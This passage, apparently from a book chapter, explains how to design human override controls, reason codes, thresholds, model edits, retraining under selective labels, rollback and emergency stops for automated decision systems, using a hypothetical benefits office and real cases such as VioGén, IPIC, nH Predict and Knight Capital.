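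The first view should present the inputs as facts to compare, not as reasons for suspicion. It can show "address on form", "address in register" and the two dates, but a red "mismatch" label would reveal the model's assessment before the reviewer had formed one. Hiding the score can't make reviewers fully independent, because they know why claims end up in this queue.

The table deliberately omits similar past claims because the office has investigated few of its refusals. It could add past claims to the second view once it has enough reliable outcomes, and then test whether they help.

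If the second view adds one minute per claim, 100 stopped claims would take an extra 100 minutes a day, and the office's three reviewers have only 80 to spare. Showing the second view only when a reviewer wants to release a claim would save time, but it would also make refusing quicker than releasing, much as CSG's plan for Michigan favoured agreeing with the software.

At £10 for a 10-minute review, the extra 100 minutes cost £100 a day. A wrong stop costs £200, so the new screen would pay for itself if it helped reviewers override one more wrong stop every two days, as long as they didn't also release more bad claims.

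## Building the control that changes a result

When reviewer R17 presses "release" on claim 48213, the click only adds an entry to a database. Other software then has to read that entry, lift the stop, instruct the bank to pay, and correct every system that has already received the stop. If one of these steps fails, the screen may show the claim as released while the claimant still has no rent money.

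### One override from start to finish

Opening the claim reserves it for R17, so two reviewers can't decide it at the same time. The reservation should lapse after perhaps half an hour, in case R17 leaves the claim unfinished.

R17 can accept, reject, amend or escalate the model's output. Accepting the stop refuses the payment, and rejecting it pays the full £640. If the tenancy agreement gave the rent as £610, R17 could amend the result to pay that amount. Escalating sends the claim and R17's question to a specialist or supervisor. Reviewers who cannot escalate must guess when they are unsure.

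"Reject" is a poor label for a button because it means different things in different offices. In Oracle's software manual page *Rejecting the Case*, rejecting a case sends it back to an analyst for more work. In HMRC's *Tax Credits Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its staff, rejecting a claim means turning it down. In the benefits office, rejecting the model's output would mean paying the claim. Buttons labelled "Pay £640" and "Refuse payment" avoid the confusion.

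R17 then picks a reason code. The office should choose which decisions also need a second signature based on the harm a mistake could do. It might require one for any payment above £2,000, or for a refusal that could make someone lose their home. It should not require one just because someone disagrees with the model, as CSG's plan for Michigan would have done.

The software applies the change and waits for the bank to confirm it. It should notify the claimant only after that, since telling them the money is on its way does harm if the payment fails. It should also notify the team that maintains the register, because the register's data caused the stop.

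R17 may notice a mistake moments later. R17 can withdraw the decision until the payment leaves. After that, reversing it requires a new decision with its own reason, and someone may have to recover the money.

### States and permitted transitions

At any moment the claim is in one state, and the software allows only certain moves to another.

| From | Event | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A reviewer opens the claim | Under review | Nobody else has it open |
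| Under review | The reservation lapses | Waiting | No decision yet |
| Under review | The reviewer escalates | Escalated | A question is attached |
| Escalated | A specialist opens the claim | Under review | The specialist has the authority to decide |
| Under review | The reviewer accepts, rejects or amends | Decided, or awaiting second signature | A reason code is present |
| Awaiting second signature | A second reviewer agrees | Decided | It is a different person |
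| Awaiting second signature | A second reviewer disagrees | Escalated | Both reasons are on file |
| Any state before "decided" | The time limit passes | Decided | The log names the rule as the author |
| Decided | Every system confirms the change | In effect | The bank has accepted any payment |
| Decided | A system reports an error or doesn't answer | Failed | A supervisor gets an alert |
| Failed | The software or a supervisor tries again | Decided | The payment keeps its original number |
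| Decided or in effect | A mistake, new fact or appeal reopens the claim | Under review | The earlier decision stays in the log |

"Decided" and "in effect" are separate states because a system with only one of them would report success as soon as the reviewer clicked.

For example, HMRC staff can reject a tax credits claim at any time before an award, unless the claimant has already withdrawn it. Taking the money away after an award is a different procedure.

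The software has to enforce such rules when it stores a decision. If it only hides a button, a script or an older screen might still make the forbidden change. The software should also check that the claim hasn't changed since the reviewer opened it. Otherwise R17 could release the claim based on an hour-old page, minutes after a colleague had added evidence of fraud.

Under the rules in the table, a new model score can't change a person's decision on a claim, though it can be a reason to reopen the claim.

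### Faults that undo an override

Suppose the office sends payments each morning, and every night a program rescores all unpaid claims and writes the results into the field the payment system reads. The register copy is still out of date, so claim 48213 scores 0.83 again and the program restores the stop. The claim has left the queue, so R17 has no reason to check it.

The remedy is to store the model's result and the human decision in separate fields. The payment system uses the human decision if there is one, and otherwise the model's result. The nightly program may write only to the model's field.

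An override also needs a limit. R17's release covers the March rent, and a permanent release would let the claimant commit fraud later without a check. But if the register is still wrong in April, the model will stop that month's rent too. The office can prevent this by correcting the register or by attaching the confirmed address to the claim until the register is updated. If an important fact changes in the meantime, the software should return the claim to a reviewer with R17's earlier reason.

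Copies of the score cause trouble for longer. The stop may already have reached the system that prints letters, a fraud team's spreadsheet and the local council. The office needs to list everyone who receives the score, send each a correction, and compare records daily to find any that missed it. It is safer for other systems to look up the current decision each time than to keep a copy. Nobody can recall an emailed spreadsheet, so someone has to contact the people who have it.

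Payments are harder to reverse than database entries. If R17 refuses a claim at 11:08 but the payment file left for the bank at 11:00, the money has gone. The screen should show this and start the procedure for recovering the money. The software can also pay a claimant twice. If the bank accepts an instruction to pay £640 but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, the software tries again and the claimant receives £1,280. Giving each payment a unique number lets the payment system detect the repeat.

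A development team can find most of these faults by overriding a claim in a test copy of the whole system, running the nightly programs, and checking the next morning what every connected system holds.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, launched Helios on 2 October 2024 without a working way to correct errors. Helios lets border officers search watchlists held in separate systems. It isn't an AI system, but the fault would be the same if it were. In the old system, a dedicated team had corrected errors in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the source data could correct a record, and officers had no dedicated system for reporting errors to that owner.

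The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, later reprimanded the department. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, staff sent 87 correction requests in the first 10 days to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The department had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to tell which record needed correcting. Staff got a temporary reporting form on 25 October 2025, more than a year after launch. By March 2026, they had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

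If an officer let a wrongly listed traveller through, the wrong record stayed in place, so the traveller could face the same check on the next trip.

### Effort as a design choice

Every control makes some choices easier than others. If accepting the system's decision takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to accept it that is unrelated to the case.

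In the benefits office, reviewers who catch 75% of the wrong stops release 45 good claims a day. Spending two minutes writing about each release would take 90 minutes a day, more than the three reviewers have to spare.

It makes sense to ask why someone disagreed with the system, because the answer may reveal a fault, and if the system is usually right, people won't have to explain disagreements often. But an office that asks only about disagreements learns nothing about careless acceptance. It could ask for a reason code whether the person agrees or disagrees, and make longer comments optional. At five seconds per code, 100 claims a day would take about eight minutes.

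The UK Home Office's IPIC tool ("Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases") recommends which migrants' cases officials should consider next for particular immigration actions. Privacy International, a British campaign group, obtained documents about it through a year of freedom of information requests. The group reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, so the choice that leads towards enforcement becomes final sooner.

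The Home Office disputes the conclusion. Its account appears in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), which let the department withhold parts of the documents. The department told the regulator that IPIC applies fixed rules and isn't trained, and that a person reviews every recommendation behind a decision that would affect a migrant. It said it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, since an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

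That last step means that accepting takes more than one click if the official goes on to act. It provides a second check only if the official thinks again at that point, and someone who has already accepted the recommendation may simply copy it across. The documents show which choice takes less work inside the tool, but not how often officials accepted a recommendation they should have rejected. The ICO had no need to measure that, because it was deciding what the public could see.

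Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (August 2025) argues that "design nudges" and inconsistent guidance lead officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may in effect be solely automated. The group had listed no outcome by May 2026. An October 2026 report by the Open Rights Group, another campaign group, also discussed IPIC, according to UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions.

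### Scores that police could only raise

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack a woman again after she reports him. Officers answer questions, such as whether he used a weapon, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time, while at the highest she gets an alarm button and regular patrols near her home.

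Officers using Spain's VioGén algorithm could reportedly raise its result by hand but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

The one-way control makes that figure hard to interpret, though it is often taken as a sign of automation bias. Officers could not lower a score they thought was too high, so the 95% may include cases where they disagreed with the score. The figure also doesn't show how many scores were too low. If the formula had been right in 95% of cases, officers could have kept 95% of the results without making a mistake.

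The argument for a one-way control rests on how unequal the two errors are. A score that is too high wastes police time, while one that is too low can leave a woman without protection from someone who then kills her. Let *G* be the benefit of correctly lowering a score, *H* the harm of wrongly lowering one, and *q* the chance that an officer who wants to lower it is right. Allowing the change does more good than harm only if

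q × G > (1 − q) × H

If H is 50 times G, officers have to be right more than 98% of the time. Few offices could show that their staff are that accurate. A ban also protects officers from pressure, for instance from a superior who is short of patrols.

But G depends on what the police could do with the time they save. If every patrol is busy, an hour spent on a woman in little danger is an hour not spent on another woman. If that makes G a quarter of H, officers need to be right only 80% of the time. A one-way control also leaves no way to correct a plain mistake, such as a wrongly ticked box about a weapon, and officers who can't undo an increase may hesitate to make one.

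Requiring stronger justification for lowering a score would meet most of these objections. Police could require a second signature, or a new questionnaire with the reasons on file. Allegheny County similarly required a supervisor's approval to screen out a "mandatory" referral. It should always be possible to correct a wrong answer, because that changes only the facts and the formula still produces the score.

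The power to raise a score protects people only if officers know when to use it. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes one case in which the score from Spain's VioGén system proved too low. A single case can't show whether officers missed a warning sign or the available facts contained none. Comprehensive figures on the system's effectiveness might, but The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not published any and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. Spain overhauled VioGén in January 2025 after criticism.

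### Reason codes and free text

A useful reason code tells someone what to repair.

| Code | Example | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Source data out of date | Register copy predates the move | Register team |
| Data belongs to someone else | Software matched the wrong bank account | Developers |
| Fact outside the model | Landlord confirms the tenancy by phone | Model owner |
| Rule doesn't suit the case | Rule assumes one household at each address | Whoever sets the rules |
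| Output looks right | Documents confirm that the tenancy is false | Nobody, apart from spot checks |
| Can't tell | Documents contradict each other | Supervisor |

Hospitals have years of experience with lists of override reasons, because software warns doctors about risks such as drug interactions, and many systems prompt doctors for a reason when they override a warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* analysed more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals that offered a menu of 11 reasons. Staff chose none of them for 37.7% of the overrides. The most common choice, at 43.3%, was "physician approved override", which records who allowed the override but not why. Staff typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC".

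Codes can also mix up disagreement and delay. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a warning about blood pressure in kidney patients 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, none of which means the warning was wrong. An analyst who looked only at the override rate could conclude that doctors distrusted the warning, when they were mostly putting off a decision. The menu needs a separate option for "not now", with a date for the case to return.

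Free text can reveal faults that nobody thought to include in the menu. At Partners HealthCare, an American hospital group, a student reading override comments noticed by chance that some pointed to faulty alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. The group found five malfunctions this way. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then tested the idea systematically by examining every alert rule with at least 10 override comments and judging by hand whether it was broken.

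*Identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary by the software vendor Extract Systems, reports that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. The researchers also compared ways of deciding which rules to check first. A simple statistical classifier that sorted the comments by their wording worked best, and a rough search for irritable comments did nearly as well. Ranking the rules by how often people commented did worse than a random order.

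The hospitals' alerts followed fixed rules, so a person could establish that one was broken. A trained model is harder to judge because it makes mistakes even when it works as designed. The benefits office's model is wrong about 60 stops a day under those conditions, so an angry comment about one of them may reveal nothing new. Comments are most likely to expose a fault when several reviewers describe the same odd detail, such as addresses that are always a month old.

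Reviewers also need a reason to write something useful. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some override reasons passed responsibility to another person, although other users often couldn't see these reasons. A doctor who writes "pharmacist to check" may believe the message has reached the pharmacist. The screen should show when a comment will only be stored in the log. If a comment asks someone to act, the software should deliver it to them and show the writer the reply.

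Partners HealthCare began reading its override comments every day. The benefits office could do the same. If a tenth of its 100 daily reviews produced a comment, a supervisor could read all ten in a few minutes.

### A small power to adjust

Being able to change a model's results also affects whether people are willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well school students had done in a standardised test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, and were paid more for accuracy. They knew that the model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points.

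In the first experiment, about a third of the participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. About three-quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, or change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. People who could modify the model's forecasts also performed better, because they used the model more.

A second experiment varied the limit. About 70% of the participants who could adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it, compared with just under half of those who couldn't, and it made little difference whether the limit was 10 points, 5 or 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but did not much care how much. In a third experiment, people who could modify the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose the model again.

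This finding is useful to an organisation whose staff ignore a good model. It can let staff make small changes and still gain most of the model's accuracy. But a change of 2 points can hardly improve a forecast that is wrong by 40, so a control can win people's trust without letting them correct a serious error. The danger is greater where the model is often wrong, as in the benefits office. A reviewer there might be able to lower a score from 0.83 to 0.81, but the claim would still be above the threshold of 0.70 and the claimant would still go unpaid.

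Also, the participants made forecasts for a small bonus and had no caseload or manager. A caseworker who can change a result may still avoid doing so if it is bad for their job.

### Targets that cancel the control

An American lawsuit alleges that this happened at UnitedHealth, a health insurer. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from the insurer's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs are patients, or the estates of patients, who had private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. They claim that the company used the program to deny care that the patients' policies covered.

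The plaintiffs allege that the company told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who didn't. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and has described it as a guide to the care a patient may need. No court has yet decided which account is true.

If the allegation is accurate, an override button would have been of little use, because overrides that the software allowed would still have counted against the case manager who made them. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a case manager who gave a patient one extra day would miss the target. Even if the company applied the target to an average, a case manager with 30 such patients could add only six days in total before having to shorten other stays.

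The case has survived in a narrower form. The remaining claims depend on the company's policy documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, including records of whether the technology was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

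The plaintiffs also want to represent other patients, and in May 2026 the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether they can. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the deadline for doing so had passed more than a year earlier.

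Whatever the outcome, an organisation can look for the same problem in its own targets. A supervisor in the benefits office might set a goal of 36 reviews a day, which leaves no slack if each claim takes 10 minutes. A reviewer who phones a landlord and waits 15 minutes for an answer falls behind, while one who refuses the claim without calling does not. Legal protection for staff who override decisions, such as that in the Platform Work Directive, is hard to apply here because nobody has punished the override itself. To fix this, the office would have to count the phone call as work and measure reviewers by how often they are right.

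## Changing rules, thresholds and models, and stopping the system

If reviewers in the benefits office release 10 claims a day for the same reason, a change to the system might make that work unnecessary. Someone has to notice the pattern, find its cause and choose a remedy that affects as few other claims as possible.

### When overrides point to a fault

A high override rate alone does not reliably show that an alert is malfunctioning. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up warning at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff dismissed these eleven about 95% of the time, but they also dismissed the others 75% of the time, on average.

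A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff identified the causes by discussing the worst warnings. One warning appeared whenever a doctor opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Several others existed to meet regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply remove them. Overrides of a warning about infection isolation rose sharply in April 2023, although technical staff found no faulty logic or software change. The hospital had ended universal masking at about that time.

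Staff can also be wrong to override. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings to be inappropriate, mostly because the combination put the patient at risk. A clinic that switches off a warning because doctors ignore it might remove one they should have followed.

The benefits office should expect dozens of overrides a day even when its model works as designed. The office should look for a cluster with a shared cause, such as 10 overrides in a week with the same reason code and faulty input. A supervisor can then check the overridden claims against the records, along with similar claims where the reviewer agreed with the model.

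Reviewers should be able to propose a change, and a supervisor should be able to hold the affected claims immediately. The model owner decides on the permanent change, but someone who doesn't report to the model owner should test it on past claims first. Otherwise, a model owner under pressure to shorten the queue could do so by stopping fewer claims.

### Adding a rule after the model

Suppose 10 of the 60 wrong stops each day involve people who have just moved, like the person who made claim 48213. The office could add a rule that cancels a stop if an address mismatch caused it and the tenancy began after the date of the register copy. The model and its scores would stay the same.

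A developer can test the rule on last month's claims before it goes live. Suppose the test shows that, each day, the rule would have released the 10 good claims and one bad claim that reviewers would have refused. Without the rule, reviewing all 11 claims costs £110. Reviewers catch 75% of wrong stops, so 2.5 of the good claims stay unpaid, at a loss of £500. The office therefore loses £610 a day without the rule, compared with £200 for the bad claim with it.

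The rule is a stopgap until someone repairs the register feed. After that, it would only help people with false addresses, so it needs an expiry date. The office also has to decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

Rules can check a large language model's output too, if software can test the condition. For example, a rule could hold back any letter that states a different payment from the one in the payment system. But a rule can't reliably detect whether a summary leaves out something important.

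### Moving the threshold

With a higher threshold, the model stops fewer claims, both good and bad. Suppose the office raises it so that the model stops 60 claims a day, 30 of them correctly. Wrongful stops fall from 60 to 30, but 20 bad claims get through instead of 10.

The table assumes that each mistake costs £200, a review costs £10, and reviewers release 75% of the good claims they see.

| Each day | Stop 100 claims | Stop 60 claims |
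|---|---|---|
| Good claims stopped | 60 | 30 |
| Bad claims stopped | 40 | 30 |
| Bad claims paid without a check | 10 | 20 |
| Good claims refused after review | 15 | 7.5 |
| Loss from wrong refusals | £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Loss from bad claims paid without a check | £2,000 | £4,000 |
| Cost of reviews | £1,000 | £600 |
| Total | £6,000 | £6,100 |

If nobody reviewed the stops, the higher threshold would be better, with losses of £10,000 a day against £14,000 for the lower one. With reviewers, the two are nearly equal. If reviewers also release 10% of the bad claims they see, the higher threshold is slightly better, with a total of £6,700 against £6,800.

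The threshold therefore can't be chosen on financial grounds here. The higher threshold means that each day 30 fewer people with good claims have to wait and 10 more bad claims are paid. Whoever chooses the threshold should be answerable for both effects and check whether the change helps some groups of claimants more than others.

The override rate would be misleading. For a faultless reviewer it would fall from 60% to 50%, which looks like an improvement, even though twice as many bad claims would go unchecked. Claim 48213, which scored 0.83, would still be stopped unless the new threshold were higher than that.

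A threshold also needs a score, and a language model that writes a summary doesn't normally score the summary's accuracy. The office would need a separate model to do that.

### Editing the curves of an additive model

Some models are simple enough for people to edit directly. A *generalized additive model* adds up a separate contribution from each input:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

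Each *f* is a curve that shows how the contribution changes with one input, such as a patient's age. Because the contributions are added, a person can change one curve without altering the others.

In the benefits office's model, an address mismatch adds 0.45 to the score. If the model owner cut that to 0.20, claim 48213 would score 0.58 and go through. A claim with an invented address might also go through, because the edit applies to every mismatch.

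Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer with doctors to let users edit such curves on screen (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, draws a straight line across it or makes it rise steadily. The tool then recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a subgroup such as women. It also shows what the affected patients have in common and saves every version with a note, so users can undo edits.

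The team used it on a model that predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. The predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The doctors had no good evidence that such old patients were safer, so they set the risk equal to that of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 records, the edit affected 28 patients and caused the model to misclassify two survivors as likely to die. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

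The same model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them earlier and more intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, these patients could lose the care that had kept them alive, so the team removed asthma's effect on the score. A sensible correction like this can lower the model's measured accuracy, because the test records come from the same hospitals and contain the same pattern.

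Seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model liked it but disagreed about what to change. Five thought it made sense for the model to mark down applicants with almost no debt, who may have little experience of borrowing, but two of those five removed the penalty. There was also concern that anyone could add any relationship they wanted. Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't rule out bias or deliberate manipulation. Their study measured whether people found the tool useful, not whether the edited models led to better decisions.

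### Correcting an intermediate judgement

A *concept bottleneck model* lets a person correct an intermediate step. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes it as a set of detectors that estimate whether certain concepts people can understand are present, and a second model that works out the result from those concepts alone. If a detector reports dots on a picture of unmarked skin, the user can change "dots" to absent, and the second model recalculates the result.

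In the benefits office, one concept might be "claimant lives at this address". Reviewer R17 could change it from no to yes and see the score fall. The correction affects only that claim, but if reviewers keep correcting the same concept, developers know which detector to repair.

Corrections of this kind can work well in experiments. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested an image classifier that relies on a written caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% on the 20 flower classes the classifier got wrong most often. But the experimenters took that concept from the known right answer, which a reviewer with a difficult case doesn't have.

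A correction does little if the model can bypass its concepts. In a problem called *leakage*, the numbers that represent the concepts also carry other clues to the final answer, and the second model learns to use those clues. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports that severe leakage made corrections less effective on one set of images. Its design gives the concepts to a large language model as words instead of numbers, and corrections then consistently improved the results. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models that depended more on their concepts responded more strongly to corrections, including wrong ones, so a reviewer's mistakes do more damage in those models.

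### The limits of editing large language models

A large language model has billions of internal values and no separate curve for each input. Researchers can find patterns inside it that correspond to concepts, but changing those patterns doesn't reliably correct its answers.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 patient cases and messages, some of which needed urgent attention. One of their models, Steerling-8B, has 33,732 built-in medical concepts that people can adjust. In the doctor-written cases, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. The best setting for adjusting hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of the misses but turned 25 of the correct detections into misses. Adjusting random concepts did about as well, correcting 26 misses and causing 29 new ones.

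A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected only 65 of 144 hazards, although its internal values contained enough information to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The most successful of three methods for using that information corrected 19 of the 79 misses but caused the model to miss four hazards it had previously detected.

The study is a preprint, the two models are small by current standards, and their answers were scored by software that looked for keywords. Larger models might respond differently. A customer who uses a commercial model through a supplier usually can't change its internal values, but can still change the instructions, the documents the model receives, the rules that check its output and, if the supplier allows it, the model version.

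### What happened to the tutors' feedback

Instructions are easy to change, but reviewers may never find out whether their corrections had any effect. Eight tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues had this problem when they spent three months reviewing an AI learning assistant.

In week 9, the researchers used the tutors' feedback to revise the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant follows. The changes were mainly instructions to keep background explanations short and give less away in hints. The tutors also got a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, share them with colleagues, receive comments on their feedback and message students.

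The tutors valued the new filter and the contact with colleagues, but in the final workshop they still doubted whether their feedback made a difference. One asked whether anyone would use the reviews to improve the assistant. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks and seen one update, so more frequent updates might have reassured them.

The tutors also lacked a common standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can make these disagreements visible, but someone in charge still has to decide how the assistant should behave.

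When the model owner acts on a comment, the benefits office could tell R17 what changed and from what date. If the model owner rejects the suggestion, R17 should get the reason.

### Why retraining on overrides misleads

Each override gives developers a labeled example for retraining the model, but reviewers see only the 100 claims a day that the model stops. The 10 bad claims among the 900 it passes never get a label, so the model can't learn to catch them. If developers assume that every paid claim was good, they will label those 10 as good too, and retraining will reinforce the model's errors.

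Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps someone in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released.

Random checks of paid claims can supply some of the missing labels, but slowly. If reviewers check 9 of the 900 claims passed each day, they find about one bad claim every ten working days, so collecting 100 examples would take about 1,000 working days, or four years.

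Checking the riskiest passed claims finds bad ones faster than checking at random. If the 50 riskiest include five of the 10 bad claims, checking nine of those 50 each day finds nearly one a day on average. These checks would miss the five bad claims among the other 850, so the office also needs some random checks. It should record how likely each claim was to be checked, so that developers can weight the claims correctly in training.

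Weighting can't replace the checks, because if reviewers never see a certain kind of claim, there are no examples of it to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical corrections often fail for this reason.

A model can do worse than guessing on cases nobody tested. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, using data only from patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients, but between 0.381 and 0.478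 among untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues trace this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal electrocardiogram usually gets the test only if something else, such as their symptoms, worries the doctor. Many of the tested patients with normal readings are therefore ill, and the model learns to treat a normal reading as a danger sign.

For untested patients, the researchers had to use a different outcome, serious heart events within 30 days. This may explain part of the drop but is unlikely to explain all of it, because models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an electrocardiogram still scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the same outcome.

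The same thing could happen in the benefits office if staff checked ordinary-looking claims only after a tip-off. Most of the ones they checked might turn out to be fraudulent, and a model trained on those results without data on the tip-offs would learn to rate ordinary-looking claims as likely fraud.

### When reviewers share an error

A model can still learn things from reviewers' decisions that it can't learn from outcomes. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a child welfare hotline whose model predicted whether a child would later be placed outside the home. Many children at risk need help other than placement, so the researchers trained a model on experts' decisions where the experts seemed to agree, and on the recorded outcomes elsewhere. The new model was better at identifying high-risk cases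 that the placement records missed.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. The researchers warn that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the data alone can't show whether they do. For example, a model trained on the fraud findings of Michigan's investigators would have learned their error in averaging wages, and the investigators' agreement would have made those findings look reliable.

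A successful intervention can also make a correct warning look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a warning that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Doctors treat the patient, the fall never happens, and the later data seem to show a false alarm. In the benefits office, a claimant might correct a false address as soon as a reviewer asks about it, and the final record would show that the model had stopped a good claim.

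The office should therefore record the reviewer's verdict and the result of any later investigation in separate fields, and leave the second empty if nobody investigated. Someone outside the team should investigate some of the claims that all the reviewers agree on. Before a retrained model goes live, developers should test it on a random sample of all claims, not just stopped ones.

### Returning to an earlier version

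Rollback is useful when a new model behaves badly and nobody yet knows why. It works only if the old version is still compatible with the rest of the system. Model 4.1 might need a data format that the office no longer uses, or give generally higher scores than the new model, so that the current threshold of 0.70 stops 150 claims a day instead of 100. The office should save and restore the model, data preparation code, threshold and rules together.

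Rollback also leaves past decisions in place. If model 4.2 ran for three days before the office withdrew it, someone has to use the decision log to find the claims it affected and review them again.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made its situation worse with a rollback on 1 August 2012. Its software used no machine learning, but it traded far faster than anyone could check. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

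Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. In the days before the failure, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched the old program on, so new orders started it again. Years earlier, Knight had moved the function that signaled when an order was complete, and it hadn't tested the old program since, so the server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled.

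In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, sound an alarm or stop the orders.

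Staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and the old program started running on those too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

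### Specifying a full stop

If a system can do serious harm within minutes, staff should stop it first and look for the cause afterwards. To make this possible, the organization must decide in advance when to stop the system, who may stop it and what happens to its work.

| Part | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The model stops more than 40, or fewer than 5, of any 200 claims in a row; or releases fail to reach the bank |
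| Authority | Software halts scoring at these limits; any supervisor may halt it sooner; restarting takes the model owner and a second person |
| Fallback | Pay returning claimants whose details haven't changed; reviewers handle the rest |
| Drill | Twice a year, with a record of how long the halt took and what happened to waiting claims |

The model normally stops about 20 of every 200 claims, so chance alone would very rarely push the number above 40. The lower limit matters too, because a model that suddenly stops no claims creates no queue or complaints. Neither limit would detect a model that stops the usual number of claims but picks the wrong ones, so supervisors need the power to act on their own judgement.

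Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. A supervisor who halts scoring by mistake causes a few hours of extra work, so the office shouldn't punish anyone for a false alarm made in good faith. The halt also has to cover refusals and letters already waiting to go out. Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task is harder, because it may leave the work half done.

The fallback in the table lets the office pay some claims during a halt and send the rest to reviewers, but the office can't do this for long. If 850 claims a day qualify for payment, reviewers have to handle the other 150. Three reviewers can manage 108, so the queue grows by 42 claims a day.

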